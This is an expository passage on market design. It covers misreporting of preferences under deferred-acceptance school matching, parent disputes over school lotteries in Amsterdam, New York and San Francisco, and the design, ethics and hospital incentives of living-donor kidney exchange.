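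This confusion also affects people who have used the system. Alex Rees-Jones and Samuel Skowronek gave a matching task to 1,714 American medical students who had just gone through the national match for hospital training posts. The students were told that the task used the same mechanism, but 23 per cent still misreported their preferences.

Other people understand the advice but don't believe it. When Betheny Gross and colleagues interviewed parents in Denver and New Orleans, some said they had listed only one or two schools to "outwit" the algorithm. They feared that if they listed a less popular school fourth or fifth, the system would treat it as acceptable and skip their first choices to fill its seats. Both cities capped the length of lists, but these parents left lines empty, so the cap does not explain their short lists.

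It is hard to tell how common such distrust is. In a telephone survey in Israel, only three people said they had misreported because they misunderstood or mistrusted the system. But only 29 of the 53 respondents who had ranked an unfunded place above a funded one, or left the funded one out, admitted it, so their stated reasons may not be reliable either.

### Schools that seem out of reach

People are more likely to misreport when their chances of admission are poor, and this is the best-supported finding about who misreports. In Israel, applicants whom no programme would admit were about twice as likely as others to misreport in a way that could be detected. This could mean that weaker students make more mistakes, or that people avoid ranking places they do not expect to get.

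An experiment by Shengwu Li helps separate these explanations. Groups of four people ranked four cash prizes worth up to $1.25. Each person had a random priority score from 1 to 10, and those with higher scores generally received their prizes first. The best strategy was to rank the prizes from largest to smallest, but 29 per cent of lists were in a different order. Hassidim and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people with a score of 1 were about 37 percentage points more likely to misreport than people with a score of 10. Since the scores were random, low ability cannot explain the difference. In Freer and colleagues' experiment, people who did better on a reasoning test were less likely to submit honest lists.

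There is similar evidence from Hungary, where the government cut the number of scholarships in some university fields but not others. In the fields with cuts, the share of applicants who ranked an unfunded place above the funded one, or left the funded one out, more than quadrupled.

Some of these omissions may be harmless, since leaving off a school that is truly out of reach does not affect a child's placement. Some families may not bother to research or list such a school. In Chile, most college applicants had room for more programmes on their lists, and only 43 per cent of these applicants listed their stated favourite first. But indifference does not explain the misreporting in Li's experiment, where participants had to rank all four prizes. Those who misreported lost an average of 21 cents a round, when average winnings were about 64 cents.

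### Loss aversion

Dreyfuss, Heffetz and Rabin (2019), in *Expectations-Based Loss Aversion May Help Explain Seemingly Dominated Choices in Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, propose that some people misreport to protect themselves from disappointment. Loss aversion means that a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. In their theory, people judge a result against what they expected, and listing a long shot raises their hopes of getting it, which makes a rejection more disappointing.

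A simplified version of the model shows how this could work. Suppose an applicant is sure of an unfunded place and has a one in ten chance of a scholarship worth 10 to her. If she lists the scholarship, her expected benefit is 1. She also compares whatever happens with what might have happened. One time in ten she wins, and feels a gain of 10 compared with the nine-tenths chance of getting nothing extra, which adds 0.1 × 0.9 × 10 = 0.9. Nine times in ten she misses out, and feels a loss of 10 compared with the one-tenth chance of winning. This subtracts 0.9 multiplied by the weight she gives losses relative to gains. If that weight is more than about 2.1, she does better to leave the scholarship off her list.

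Dreyfuss and colleagues used Li's data to compare their loss-aversion model with a standard model in which people sometimes choose at random and make fewer mistakes when mistakes are expensive. The loss-aversion model fitted much better, with losses weighing about twice as much as gains. It also fitted a later version of the experiment with stakes 12 times higher. These results are good evidence against simple carelessness but weaker evidence against misunderstanding. Someone who wrongly believed that ranking a safe prize first would improve her chances of getting it would produce a similar pattern.

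They also argue that this mistaken belief cannot explain why people leave out the funded place altogether, since doing so does not improve their chances of getting the unfunded one. This argument seems weaker than it first appears, because an applicant who has put the unfunded place first may see no reason to list the funded one below it. If she is rejected for the unfunded place, she will be rejected for the funded one too.

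People may also leave out schools to spare their pride, because a school they did not apply to cannot reject them. Dreyfuss and colleagues find this implausible where the authorities publish each programme's minimum score, because applicants can see which programmes they would have got into anyway. Rees-Jones and Shorrer conclude that several of these explanations may be true at once. The Israeli surveys support this, since some people said their chances were slim and others said they were trying to improve them.

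### Making honesty easier to recognise

Li proposed a stricter standard than strategy-proofness. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof if, from the first point at which honesty and a given alternative differ, the worst result of being honest is at least as good as the best result of the alternative. DA does not meet this standard. A student who honestly ranks X first might end up at Z, while ranking Y first might get her Y. To see that honesty is still best, she has to compare the two lists separately for each set of rankings that other families might submit.

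When a mechanism calls people in order of priority and lets each choose from what is left, they get whatever they pick, so picking anything but their favourite is plainly worse. Li found fewer misreports when people chose in turn than when they submitted lists. This result does not show whether the people who misreported on lists were confused or loss-averse, because choosing in turn both makes the best choice clearer and means that nobody has to hope for a prize and then miss it.

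Families can choose in turn only if there is a single priority order for everyone, such as exam scores. Most school systems give different children priority at different schools, and Itai Ashlagi and Yannai Gonczarowski proved that no obviously strategy-proof procedure can always reproduce the results of deferred acceptance (DA).

Better explanations would be easier to introduce, but experiments on them have had mixed results. The experiments described here all used top trading cycles, which is also strategy-proof. When Guillen and Rustamdjan Hakimov used it to assign topics to students in a class, students were more honest if they were told plainly that honesty was best. They were less honest if they were told how the mechanism worked, even when they also got the advice. In an earlier experiment by Guillen and Alexander Hing, advice from a third party reduced honesty whether it was right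 or wrong. Rees-Jones and Shorrer suggest that the wording may explain the difference, because the classroom students were told more directly that honesty was the best strategy.

### What misreporting costs

Most misreports under deferred acceptance do not change the outcome. *Stable Matching with Mistaken Agents* (Artemov, Che and He, 2022) compares three studies of applicants who ranked an unfunded place above the identical funded one or left the funded one out. Such mistakes appeared in 17 per cent of the relevant applications in Hungary, 35 per cent in Australia and 19 per cent in Israel. In Israel, only three to ten of the 130 applicants who made one lost a scholarship because of it. Between 1 and 20 per cent of the mistakes changed the outcome in Australia, and between 4 and 19 per cent did in Hungary, depending on the version of the Hungarian study. The ranges are wide because researchers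 do not know how high on the list these applicants would have put the funded place.

Artemov and colleagues also prove that DA can produce nearly the same result as it would with honest lists, even when nearly everyone misreports, if the market is large enough and the mistakes do people very little harm. The families in Barbados who left out schools they could not have got into made mistakes of this kind.

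The average loss from a costly mistake was over $3,000 in Hungary and over $5,000 in Israel. In Hungary, better-off applicants made costly mistakes more often, which left more scholarship money for poorer ones, but mistakes may not help the poor elsewhere.

A school authority that adopts DA cannot expect families to trust it just because economists have proved that honesty is safe. It can still give them simple, true advice, which was impossible under the Boston mechanism, and DA protects most of those who ignore the advice. It protects them better than EADA and the rank-minimising mechanism do. In the Colchester experiment, misreporting hurt participants two or three times as often under those mechanisms as under DA.

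## Why parents resist school lotteries

Parents who understand a school match and rank schools honestly can still object to it. Deferred acceptance (DA) needs a strict order of applicants at every school, but cities usually give large groups of children the same priority and order them by lottery. Parents in Amsterdam, New York and San Francisco have challenged these lotteries in court, through freedom-of-information requests and at school board meetings. Some object to the role of luck, others to the uncertainty, the work of applying, the distance to school or the shortage of good schools.

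### Amsterdam: places that parents could not swap

Amsterdam's secondary schools, through their association OSVO, introduced deferred acceptance (DA) in 2015. Before that, popular schools held their own lotteries, and children who lost had to choose from the places left over. The new system gave each child a separate lottery number for every school on their list, a method called multiple tie-breaking. Two classmates could now end up at each other's favourite schools if each drew a good number only for the school the other preferred.

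Gautier, de Haan and colleagues (2015) found in *Simulatie analyse matching en plaatsing voortgezet onderwijs Amsterdam 2015* that 1,949 of 7,510 Amsterdam pupils missed their first choice of secondary school. Swaps between two or more pupils could have moved 739 of them to a school higher on their lists. OSVO (2015) called the parents' wish to swap understandable but refused to allow it because it considered swapping unjust.

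That June a lawyer and 32 other parents took OSVO to court, according to Dutch press reports cited in Roth's *School choice in Amsterdam goes to court over tie-breaking* (2015). They wanted the first year to count as a trial, with swaps banned only from the next year. The judge ruled against them. Hessel Oosterbeek, an economist whose research had influenced the design, summarised the reasons in *The Amsterdam court rules on school choice* (2015): swaps would harm pupils higher on the waiting lists, allowing swaps once would make the system unusable in future, and the rules had been clear.

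An example from Gautier and colleagues shows how allowing swaps would distort later lotteries. Henk and Piet both want school A most, Kees wants school B most, and each school has one seat. The lottery sends Henk to B, Kees to A, and Piet to C, his second choice. Henk and Kees would like to swap, although Piet drew a better number than Henk at A. If Piet had expected swaps, he could have listed B second, even though he likes it least. His good number at B would have won him the seat, which he could have traded to Kees for A. Families would start listing popular schools they did not want so they could trade the seats, and ranking schools honestly would no longer be good advice.

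The protest still nearly ended the match. On 29 October OSVO decided to go back to lotteries at each child's chosen school, with a match only for the 500 or so children who lost. A group of parents then petitioned to keep deferred acceptance but give each child one lottery number for all schools. The group's *Geen loting, maar aangepaste matching voor middelbare scholen in Amsterdam* (2015) reports 1,200 signatures by 11 November. It adds that the judge had understood the ban on swaps well, but that the ban was hard to explain to parents. A broad majority of the city council wanted the same change, and OSVO agreed to it on 27 November, according to a press release posted by Roth (2015).

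If each child has one lottery number and schools give no priorities, deferred acceptance (DA) works like calling children in order of their numbers and letting each pick from the schools that still have room. Nobody then wants to swap with a child who picked later. Gautier and colleagues compared the two methods by rerunning the 2015 match 1,000 times with the lists pupils had submitted.

| Pupils placed | Separate number for each school | One number for all schools |
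|---|---|---|
| At their first choice | 73.6% | 82.0% |
| In their top three | 94.7% | 94.8% |
| Outside their top five | 1.5% | 2.6% |
| At random, with no listed school available | 0.9% | 1.6% |

When a child gets a separate lottery number for each school, losing at one school still leaves a new chance at the next, where the child may take a place from someone who had listed that school first. If one number counts at every school, a child who loses at one popular school will probably lose at the others too. Far more children get their first choice with a single number, but the smaller group who lose out do worse. The share getting their first choice rose most, from 62.1 to 80.5 per cent, among pupils recommended for the pre-university track, who tended to want the same schools.

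OSVO also changed the priority rules for 2016, so that a child's priority at a school counted only if the child listed that school first. The city had removed nearly all the swaps, but this rule gave some families a new reason to misreport their preferences. *Eerste analyse matching en loting vo Amsterdam 2016* (2016) therefore treated lists as honest only for pupils who had not used a priority.

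### New York: seeing the number before applying

New York also gives each child a single lottery number in its main match, so a poor number hurts the child's chances at every school that uses it to break ties. Families used to apply without knowing their numbers. Parents campaigned for disclosure under the state's freedom-of-information law, and the city first refused, then disclosed numbers on request after admissions. Since the 2022–23 round, the city has shown families their numbers before they apply, as Huang and Zhang (2025) describe in *Making school choice lotteries transparent*.

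The lottery number is a string of 32 characters, each from 0 to 9 or A to F, and the lowest strings come first. The first character puts the child in one of 16 equal bands. Epicenter NYC, a local news outlet, passes on a rule from Amélie Marian, a computer scientist and New York parent, that a number starting with 0 is in the best 6.25 per cent and one starting with F is in the worst. A closer estimate is the first character divided by 16 plus the second divided by 256, with A to F standing for 10 to 15. A sample number published by the city starts with B5, which gives 11/16 + 5/256, or about 0.71, so roughly 71 per cent of applicants would be ahead of that child.

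A child's chance of getting into a given school depends on this position in line, but also on priority groups and on where the children ahead apply. The city now shows high school applicants whether their chance at each programme is low, medium or high.

A poor lottery number can leave a family with a great deal of work. In the autumn of 2026, 86 per cent of applicants were ahead of 13-year-old Lucy Griffith. Gould (2026) reported in *'Hunger Games' vs. 'hidden gems'* that her mother Cathy, a technology executive, toured 27 high schools in six weeks. She missed work, called the search "a second job", and had to start with which schools might take Lucy instead of what Lucy needed. Lucy prepared drawings, monologues and essays for programmes that consider more than the lottery number.

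One family in a news story can't show how common this is. Of about 68,000 eighth graders who applied the year before, 58 per cent got their first choice and 82 per cent got one of their top three (Zimmer, 2026, *The high school hunt*). But these figures don't measure the work behind each list, and some families may have ranked first a school they had already settled for. Under deferred acceptance (DA) they have no reason to, since a lottery number should not change the order of anyone's list. *The Double-Edged Sword of Information* (Naghizadeh and Wang, 2026) quotes a report about a Manhattan mother who saw that her daughter had a good number and then moved more desirable schools to the top. They should have been there all along, and a parent who sees a bad number may move desirable schools down.

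Huang and Zhang argue that disclosing lottery numbers before families apply helps when families can list only a few schools. Suppose two students both prefer school A to school B, each school has one seat, and each student can list only one school. If they don't know their numbers and like A enough, both list A, so one gets nothing and B stays empty. If they know their numbers, the student with the better number lists A and the other lists B. In their laboratory experiments, which allowed lists of one or two schools, disclosure raised the share of participants who got a place and the average payoff.

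Naghizadeh and Wang show that telling students their lottery numbers before they apply can also do harm. In their example, three students each list one of three schools, and each school has one seat. Each student has an 80 per cent chance of being selective and valuing the schools at 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01, and a 20 per cent chance of being flexible and valuing them at 0.65, 0.34 and 0.01. If students know their lottery numbers, the one with the best number lists the first school, the next lists the second and the last lists the third. Everyone gets a place, and the total value averages 1. If the numbers are hidden, selective students list the first school and flexible students list the second to avoid competition. Nobody lists the third, and on average only 49 per cent of students get a place. Yet the average total value rises to 1.128, because the first school nearly always goes to a selective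 student, who values it more than a flexible student would.

In that example, disclosing lottery numbers doubles the match rate but lowers welfare. When students rank the schools differently, disclosure can also lower the match rate. Giving students only a rough idea of their numbers can be worse than telling them everything or nothing. This matters because families who struggle to interpret a number may act on little more than a rough idea of it.

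The proofs cover only lists of one school, though in simulations the harm also appeared with longer lists. New York removed its 12-choice limit in the 2024–25 round, which weakens both arguments but doesn't defeat them, because families still have to find schools worth listing. Even under the old limit, about 62 per cent of applicants listed fewer than 12 schools, according to Huang and Zhang. Neither pair of researchers analysed the admissions data needed to measure how disclosure has affected the city's match as a whole.

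### San Francisco: giving up the lottery

San Francisco lets kindergarten families rank schools across the city. The algorithm considers siblings and home addresses, and gives priority to children from the fifth of the city with historically low test scores. Maxwell (2026) reports in *SFUSD to Replace School Lottery With Neighborhood-Based Enrollment System* that the school board voted in 2018 to eliminate this system after data showed it had not reduced socioeconomic segregation as intended.

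From 2019, Irene Lo, Itai Ashlagi and colleagues worked with the San Francisco school district on a replacement for its school assignment system. They used optimisation to draw zones for families to choose within, estimated families' preferences from past applications, and simulated the resulting assignments. In an abstract reproduced in Roth's *School choice in San Francisco* (2026), they report that zones with reserved seats reduced the concentration of racial minority students in high-poverty schools and kept children close to home, but left families less choice. Citywide choice with reserved seats and priority for nearby children could reduce segregation further but made assignments less predictable, so no policy was best on every measure.

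The board approved a zone policy in 2020 but never put it into practice. Maxwell blames the pandemic, administrative problems and budget deficits. According to The Frisc's *SFUSD replacement for stressful school lottery delayed again*, officials were also considering school closures, which would have forced the researchers to redraw the zones.

In October 2026 the board dropped zones and considered two neighbourhood plans. Option B guaranteed a neighbourhood place to families who applied on time and let them apply anywhere else in the city. Option C extended the guarantee to late applicants but let families apply elsewhere only to citywide programmes, such as language immersion. In a district survey of 2,725 families, 71 per cent supported B and 48 per cent supported C.

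On 13 October the board voted to replace the lottery with neighbourhood assignment. The district says every family will have a place near home "no matter when they apply", and that families will otherwise be able to apply only to citywide programmes. This matches Option C, the less popular of the two options. The board will hold its final vote on 13 April 2027, and the new system would start with children enrolling in 2028–29.

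The district's stated reason is that families find the process confusing and cannot tell which school their child will be assigned. It also told families that luck should not decide which school a child attends. Jaime Huling, the board's vice president, added that the lottery was driving families away and that schools needed predictable enrolment. About 30 per cent of the city's children attend private schools, 8 per cent above the state average. Mission Local's *Meet the S.F. school board candidates* (2026) attributes this to frustration with the system, but the figure alone can't show that, since families also choose private schools for other reasons.

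In March 2023, San Francisco's school lottery gave 60 per cent of applicants their first choice and almost 90 per cent a school on their list (The Nation, 2024). Parents still hated it, but Boehm (2026), in *S.F. parents hate the school enrollment lottery*, found that they expected to hate its replacement more. Many doubted that the district would invest in every school as promised. In the south-east of the city, where many families bypass nearby schools, parents feared that their children would be assigned to schools without the programmes and staff available elsewhere. One of them, Roberto Guzman Rivera, asked why the district was not working on literacy and staffing instead. Some years earlier, a parent told KQED, the local public broadcaster, that the lottery was stressful but much better than being told which school her child had to attend.

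### What a different algorithm could change

When more children with equal claims want a school than it can take, an algorithm can concentrate bad luck or spread it, as Amsterdam's two kinds of lottery number did, but it cannot remove luck. The alternative is to replace chance with another criterion. San Francisco has chosen home address, which favours families who can afford to live near a good school. Officials there still have to draw the boundaries, and families will not learn which school serves them until the spring.

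Uncertainty is easier to reduce. A guaranteed place near home removes most of it but reduces choice, and New York's disclosure removes some of it without changing the match. Part of the uncertainty does not come from the algorithm. The Nation describes a San Francisco father whose son was on a school's waiting list. An enrolment official knew that a seat would come free, but state law barred the boy from taking it until another child gave it up or failed to appear.

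DA spares families from strategising, but it can add to the work of finding schools. Amsterdam's parents had to submit longer lists in 2015, so they visited more schools, and the open days became overcrowded. In New York, some parents pay thousands of dollars for coaches and advisers, while others can't leave work for a tour. Former officials who helped set up the city's process told Gould that they had made mistakes with the experience of using it. The education department has since added translations, tours and training for counsellors, which may help without any change to the algorithm.

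Changing the lottery's priorities would address the complaint about distance more directly than any other. A city politician's column in Richmond Sunset News (2026) describes working parents making two drop-offs in two directions. Giving priority to nearby children would spare many of them this, but it would not help parents who travel past the local school because they think it is bad.

An algorithm also cannot add places at good schools. Amsterdam's popular schools were 998 places short in 2015, so even a perfect match could have given only 87 per cent of children their first choice. In *Suggesties voor aanpassingen*, van der Klaauw and Oosterbeek (2020) still put the shortage at about 1,000 places a year, and thought that deferred acceptance had made it more visible. Jennifer Jennings, a sociologist who has studied New York's admissions, told Gould that the difficulty of applying there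 has distracted parents from demanding more good schools. She compared the process to musical chairs, in which somebody always ends up without a seat.

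## Kidney exchange between living donors

People can live with one kidney, so many patients have a relative or friend willing to give them one. Often that donor's kidney is incompatible with the patient. Kidney exchange lets such patients trade donors with each other. Matching them better produces more transplants, whereas a school match shares out a fixed number of places.

Blood type and tissue type determine who can give a kidney to whom. Type A blood carries the A antigen, type B carries the B antigen, type AB carries both and type O carries neither. Patients generally cannot take a kidney with an antigen they lack, so type O donors can give to patients of any blood type, but type O patients can receive only from type O donors. Tissue type matters because some patients have antibodies against proteins on other people's cells, and their immune systems would attack a kidney that carries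 those proteins.

NHS Blood and Transplant's *Annual Report on Living Donor Kidney Transplantation* (2025) covers 1,897 patient-donor pairs who entered Britain's national exchange between April 2019 and March 2025. Blood type alone ruled out a direct transplant for 39 per cent of them, tissue type alone for 35 per cent, and both for 11 per cent. The other 15 per cent were compatible, but such pairs can join in the hope of a younger or better-matched kidney.

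### Swaps and chains

In a two-way swap, each donor gives to the other pair's patient. A three-way swap can help patients whom a two-way swap would leave out. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with three pairs, labelled by the patient's blood type and then the donor's: AB–O, O–A and A–AB. The O donor gives to the O patient, the A donor to the A patient, and the AB donor to the AB patient. All three patients get a kidney, whereas a two-way swap would leave one without.

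Surgeons carry out all the operations in a swap at the same time. Otherwise a donor could back out once his own patient had a kidney, and the other pair would have given up a kidney without getting one and have no donor left to trade. Two-way swaps need four simultaneous operations and three-way swaps need six, so most exchanges cap swaps at two, three or four pairs.

A chain starts with an altruistic donor, who gives a kidney to a stranger and asks for nothing in return. That patient's own donor then gives to the patient in a second pair, whose donor gives to a third, and so on. The chain usually ends with a patient who has no donor. Every pair receives a kidney before giving one, so if a donor backs out, the next patient misses the transplant but their donor has not yet given up a kidney. The operations therefore don't have to be simultaneous.

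The Alliance for Paired Kidney Donation, an American non-profit, began the first non-simultaneous chain in 2007. *The first non-simultaneous kidney exchange chain, and the APKD's 20th anniversary* (Roth, 2026) names the altruistic donor as Matt Jones. Ron Bunnell was the first "bridge donor", a donor who gives a kidney some time after his own patient has received one. *Market Failure in Kidney Exchange* (Agarwal, Ashlagi and colleagues, 2019) describes the early chain that surgeons reported in 2009 as ten transplants over eight months, and adds that donors rarely break their promises to donate. Chains came to provide about 90 per cent of transplants at the National Kidney Registry, the largest American exchange, though most chains involved only four or five transplants.

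### Choosing the best set of matches

A patient or donor may fit into many possible swaps and chains but can take part in only one. The exchange therefore has to choose a set that doesn't overlap. In the terms of the four kinds of allocation algorithm, this is an optimiser. Its software lists every permitted swap and chain, adds up the value of the transplants in each, and looks for the non-overlapping set with the highest total:

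maximise Σ *w*(*c*) · *x*(*c*)

subject to Σ *x*(*c*) ≤ 1, summed over every *c* that includes a given participant, for each participant.

*c* is a swap or chain within the length limits, *w*(*c*) is the total weight of its transplants, and *x*(*c*) is 1 if the exchange goes ahead with it and 0 if not. The constraint prevents anyone from appearing in more than one chosen swap or chain. If every transplant has a weight of 1, the formula maximises the number of transplants.

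Choosing the best set of swaps is NP-hard once swaps can include three pairs, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly. Exchanges use integer programming methods, which can rule out large groups of combinations without checking each one.

Choosing the weights is a moral decision as well as a technical one. Suppose a fourth pair, O–AB, joins the three in the earlier example. Its patient can get a kidney only if the AB–O pair swaps with it, which breaks up the three-way swap. With equal weights, the software picks the three-way swap. If the O–AB patient's weight exceeded the combined weights of the other O patient and the A patient, it would pick the two-way swap, resulting in one fewer transplant. According to Freedman and colleagues, committees often set these weights in an ad hoc and opaque way. They list American factors such as which hospital registered the pair and whether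 the patient has ever donated an organ. They tested weights based on public opinion, but only to break ties between sets of swaps with the same number of transplants.

### How many transplants

In the United States, living donors provided 6,419 kidney transplants in 2024, 23.4 per cent of them through exchanges, according to SRTR. Exchanges thus accounted for about 1,500 transplants, up from about 400 in 2008 and 800 in 2014. UNOS's *U.S. surpasses 49,000 organ transplants while deceased organ donations dip* (2026) reports that the total from living donors rose again in 2025, to 6,521.

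Britain's exchange provided 164 of the 874 adult transplants from living donors in the year to March 2025. Between April 2021 and March 2025 it arranged 810 transplants for adults and children, of which 120 came from two-way swaps, 172 from three-way swaps and 518 from chains of two or three transplants.

Altruistic donors can also give directly to someone on the waiting list, which helps one patient instead of two or three. From 2016 to 2025, 306 British donors started chains, which produced 474 further transplants, and another 325 gave directly. The share of altruistic donors starting chains fell from two thirds in 2023/24 to 41 per cent in 2024/25. NHS Blood and Transplant (2026) attributes the fall to a change in how it scores patients who are difficult to match. More of them now count as high priority, and they get the altruistic donor's kidney first. Fewer people receive a kidney as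 a result, but those who do may have had little other chance of a transplant.

### What patients and donors agree to

A kidney exchange can go ahead only if each donor agrees to give a kidney to a stranger and each patient agrees to accept a stranger's kidney in place of a friend's or relative's. American platforms let patients and their doctors specify in advance which donors are acceptable, and also let them refuse a proposed match. Donors usually have their operation at their own hospital, where they can stay with doctors they know, and the kidney is transported to the patient.

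In Britain, 71 per cent of the transplants that the matching identified between 2021 and 2025 went ahead. Refusals account for only some of the rest, because matches also fail for medical reasons, and one failure can stop a whole swap.

Some patients have much less reason than others to join. In the British data, 72 per cent of type A patients with type O donors got a transplant through the scheme. Only 31 per cent of type O patients with type A donors did, and there were three times as many of them. Of the 96 patients whose antibodies ruled out practically every donor, three got a transplant. Taking part still makes sense for these patients, since they can wait for a kidney from a deceased donor at the same time.

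### Why swaps won consent and sales did not

Almost every country bans paying for a kidney. Economists who favour payment argue that it could end the shortage and that both the buyer and the seller would be willing. Roth calls such transactions repugnant, meaning that some people want to take part in them and others think they should not be allowed to. In a 2007 essay, he observed that money can make an otherwise admirable act repugnant, as when someone sells a kidney instead of giving it. He sorted the worries about money into three: that it turns the body into an object, coerces the poor, and leads to worse practices later.

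Kidney exchange avoids most of the problems of paying donors. A donor's reward is that someone they care about gets a kidney, so a rich patient can't outbid a poor one, and a stranger in debt has nothing to gain by joining. But exchange is still a trade. In the United States, the National Organ Transplant Act of 1984 made it a crime to transfer an organ for "valuable consideration", and a kidney given in return for another kidney might have counted. In 2007 Congress passed the Charlie W. Norwood Living Organ Donation Act to make clear that the ban does not cover paired donation. The Act did not meet the kind of organised opposition that proposals to pay donors have met.

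Survey evidence only partly supports Roth's account. In *Paying for Kidneys?*, Elías, Lacetera and Macis (2019) asked 2,666 American residents to compare the current system with a hypothetical one that paid donors. They randomly varied who paid, how much, and whether in cash. On average, 57 per cent supported payment even if it produced no extra transplants, and about 70 per cent did if it met the whole demand, while 21 per cent opposed it however many transplants it produced. Support was about 15 percentage points lower when the patient paid than when a public agency did, mainly because respondents thought payment by the patient was unfair to other patients. The amount and form of payment made no difference to support.

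Americans seem less opposed to payment for kidneys than the law would suggest, and they seem to object most when wealth decides who gets the kidney. Exchange does not raise that objection in the same way, which may explain its easy acceptance better than the idea that people dislike trade in general. However, respondents were answering questions about a hypothetical policy, and a real one would bring campaigns for and against it.

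### Global Kidney Exchange

Money became an issue again when Michael Rees, a transplant surgeon at the Toledo alliance, proposed with Roth and others to include pairs from poorer countries. In Global Kidney Exchange, a patient who has a willing donor but can't afford a transplant travels with that donor to the United States, where they join a swap or chain with American pairs. The donor may already be compatible with the patient. American insurers pay the foreign pair's hospital bill out of what they save on dialysis, which Agarwal and colleagues estimate at about $270,000 for each Medicare patient who gets a transplant. The first foreign pair, a married couple from the Philippines, took part in 2015.

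Prominent transplant doctors, including Francis Delmonico and Nancy Ascher in a 2017 article, attacked the idea, and the Council of Europe's transplant committee advised against it. Critics argue that the scheme exploits poverty, because the foreign patient gets treatment only by bringing a donor whose kidney Americans can use. An equally ill patient whose donor has an unhelpful blood type gets no offer. Critics also doubt that organisers can tell a real relative from a paid donor, or ensure that donors get proper care for years after they go home. They fear that rich countries would rely on poor ones for organs instead of helping them build their own transplant services.

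Defenders, including the philosophers Francesca Minerva, Julian Savulescu and Peter Singer in 2019, reply that both pairs get the transplant they wanted. The foreign donor wanted to save a relative and would have given that relative a kidney at home if the family could have paid the hospital. Stopping the exchange would leave the family just as poor, and the patient may well die.

The two sides disagree about whether paying for a patient's operation amounts to buying the donor's kidney. The arrangement is closer to ordinary exchange than to a sale, since the donor receives no money and has the same motive as an American donor. But the foreign pair has little power to refuse, because it cannot fall back on a direct transplant as a compatible British pair in an exchange can. The practical objections seem stronger than the objection that the kidney is being bought. They depend on facts that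 organisers could establish, such as how carefully they check relationships and whether they pay for follow-up care.

### Hospitals that keep their easiest pairs

Patients and donors mostly join a kidney exchange through a hospital. American hospitals don't have to register their patient-donor pairs with a national platform and can arrange swaps among their own patients, which sometimes means fewer transplants overall.

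Suppose hospital A has two pairs, a1 and a2, that can swap with each other. Pair a1 could also swap with b2, a pair at another hospital, and a2 could swap with b1. The two outside pairs can't swap with each other. If hospital A registers its pairs, the platform can match a1 with b2 and a2 with b1, for four transplants. If hospital A swaps a1 and a2 privately, both its patients still get kidneys but the patients in b1 and b2 don't, so there are only two transplants.

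In that case hospital A is indifferent, but a small change gives it a reason to withhold its pairs. If b2 has not registered, the platform can arrange only two transplants, either by swapping a1 with a2 or by swapping a2 with b1. Because both swaps count as equally good, the software might choose the one with b1 and leave a1's patient waiting. Hospital A can prevent this by matching its own pairs first. Unlike deferred acceptance, which protects students who report honestly, an exchange that simply maximises transplants does not protect hospitals that register all their pairs.

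Agarwal and colleagues explain why this matters so much in practice. With only blood types A and O, and a large pool, the number of possible transplants is

2 × (A–O pairs) + 1 × (A–A pairs + O–O pairs) + 0 × (O–A pairs).

Adding an A–O pair (a type A patient and a type O donor) to an exchange pool allows two more transplants, because the pair can swap with an O–A pair (a type O patient and a type A donor) that would otherwise go unmatched. A–O pairs are scarce because most type O donors can give directly to their type A patient, and they join the pool only if tissue type prevents it. Adding another O–A pair allows no more transplants, because the pool already has too many of them.

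If hospital A's pairs are both A–O, swapping privately gives its patients two certain transplants. At the National Kidney Registry, each such pair had about an 80 per cent chance of a match, so registering both would bring the hospital 1.6 transplants on average. Yet the two pairs would add four transplants to the platform by the simple formula, and just under three by the researchers' more realistic estimate. By swapping privately, the hospital does the best thing for its own patients, but other hospitals' patients miss out on transplants. This is in effect a kind of gaming, though it is hard to call it dishonest.

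### How much American hospitals matched internally

Agarwal and colleagues linked records of every American kidney transplant from January 2008 to early December 2014 with those of the three national platforms. They found that 62 per cent of exchange transplants took place within a single hospital and outside those platforms. Only 41 per cent of the hospitals that carried out exchanges used the National Kidney Registry, and these hospitals arranged 59 per cent of their exchange transplants through it.

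Internal matching is not wasteful in itself. The clearest evidence of waste is hospitals' use of type O donors, whose kidneys are the only ones that type O patients can take. In swaps within hospitals, 22.8 per cent of type O donors gave to patients of other blood types, compared with 6.5 per cent at the Registry. About half of these transplants at the Registry went to patients with so many antibodies that they had few other options, but almost none of those at the hospitals did. The researchers estimate that if hospitals had met the Registry's standard on this point alone, about 250 more transplants would have been possible over the period. They estimate that all the inefficiency together led to the loss of 240 to 500 transplants a year.

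Hospitals' protection of their own patients cannot fully explain their limited use of the Registry. It could explain why large hospitals, which have more chances to match patients internally, sent the Registry a smaller share of their exchanges when they used it. But small hospitals were the least likely to join, even though they have the most to gain from a larger pool. About 30 per cent of hospitals doing 50 transplants a year used the Registry, compared with 80 per cent of those doing 250.

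Cost is the more likely reason that some hospitals did not join. The Registry charged about $10,000 a year plus $4,000 for each transplant, and hospitals also had to pay for extra tests and paperwork. The researchers valued a transplant at over a million dollars, far more than these costs, but most of that value goes to patients and insurers. Some hospitals joined anyway, and staff at Cornell's transplant centre said that contributing to a national exchange was a main reason for taking part.

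These figures are now old. The National Kidney Registry reports 1,744 transplants in 2024, more than the official total for all exchanges, so it must count some that the official figures classify differently. Even so, its growth from a third of about 800 exchange transplants in 2014 suggests that hospitals now match a smaller share of their pairs internally.

### Rewarding hospitals for the pairs they submit

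Platforms first addressed the problem for altruistic donors, who are valuable because they start chains. When a hospital submits such a donor, most platforms promise a kidney to one of its patients who has no donor, typically at the end of a chain. After 2014 the Registry also began testing rewards for hospitals that register easily matched pairs. Agarwal and colleagues think these rewards do not reflect the number of extra transplants each pair makes possible.

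Under a proposed points system, a hospital would earn points according to the extra transplants its pairs generate, and spend them on getting kidneys for its own hard-to-match patients. This need not reduce the total number of transplants, because many pairs with a type O patient and a type A donor compete for each type O kidney, and the platform can choose which hospital's patient receives it. Suppose hospital A gives up a certain swap between two of its own pairs, a1 and a2, in return for a better chance for its other patients. The patient in a1 might then wait longer, so doctors who put the patient in front of them first could still object.

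Itai Ashlagi and Roth proposed a different safeguard, in which the platform would consider only sets of matches that include every patient a hospital could have matched by itself. When b2 is missing, the platform would have to choose the swap between a1 and a2, so hospital A would not lose a transplant by registering. Agarwal and colleagues object that the proposal assumes all pairs are present at once. In practice, pairs arrive over time, and a hospital that registers a valuable pair today deserves credit for transplants the pair makes possible later.

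Neither reward covers fees and staff time, so the researchers suggest that insurers reimburse these costs or that the government require hospitals to take part. They estimate that more transplants are lost because hospitals don't pool their pairs than because rewards are badly designed. Requiring hospitals to take part would not have to create a monopoly, since the American market could support two or three national platforms of efficient size.

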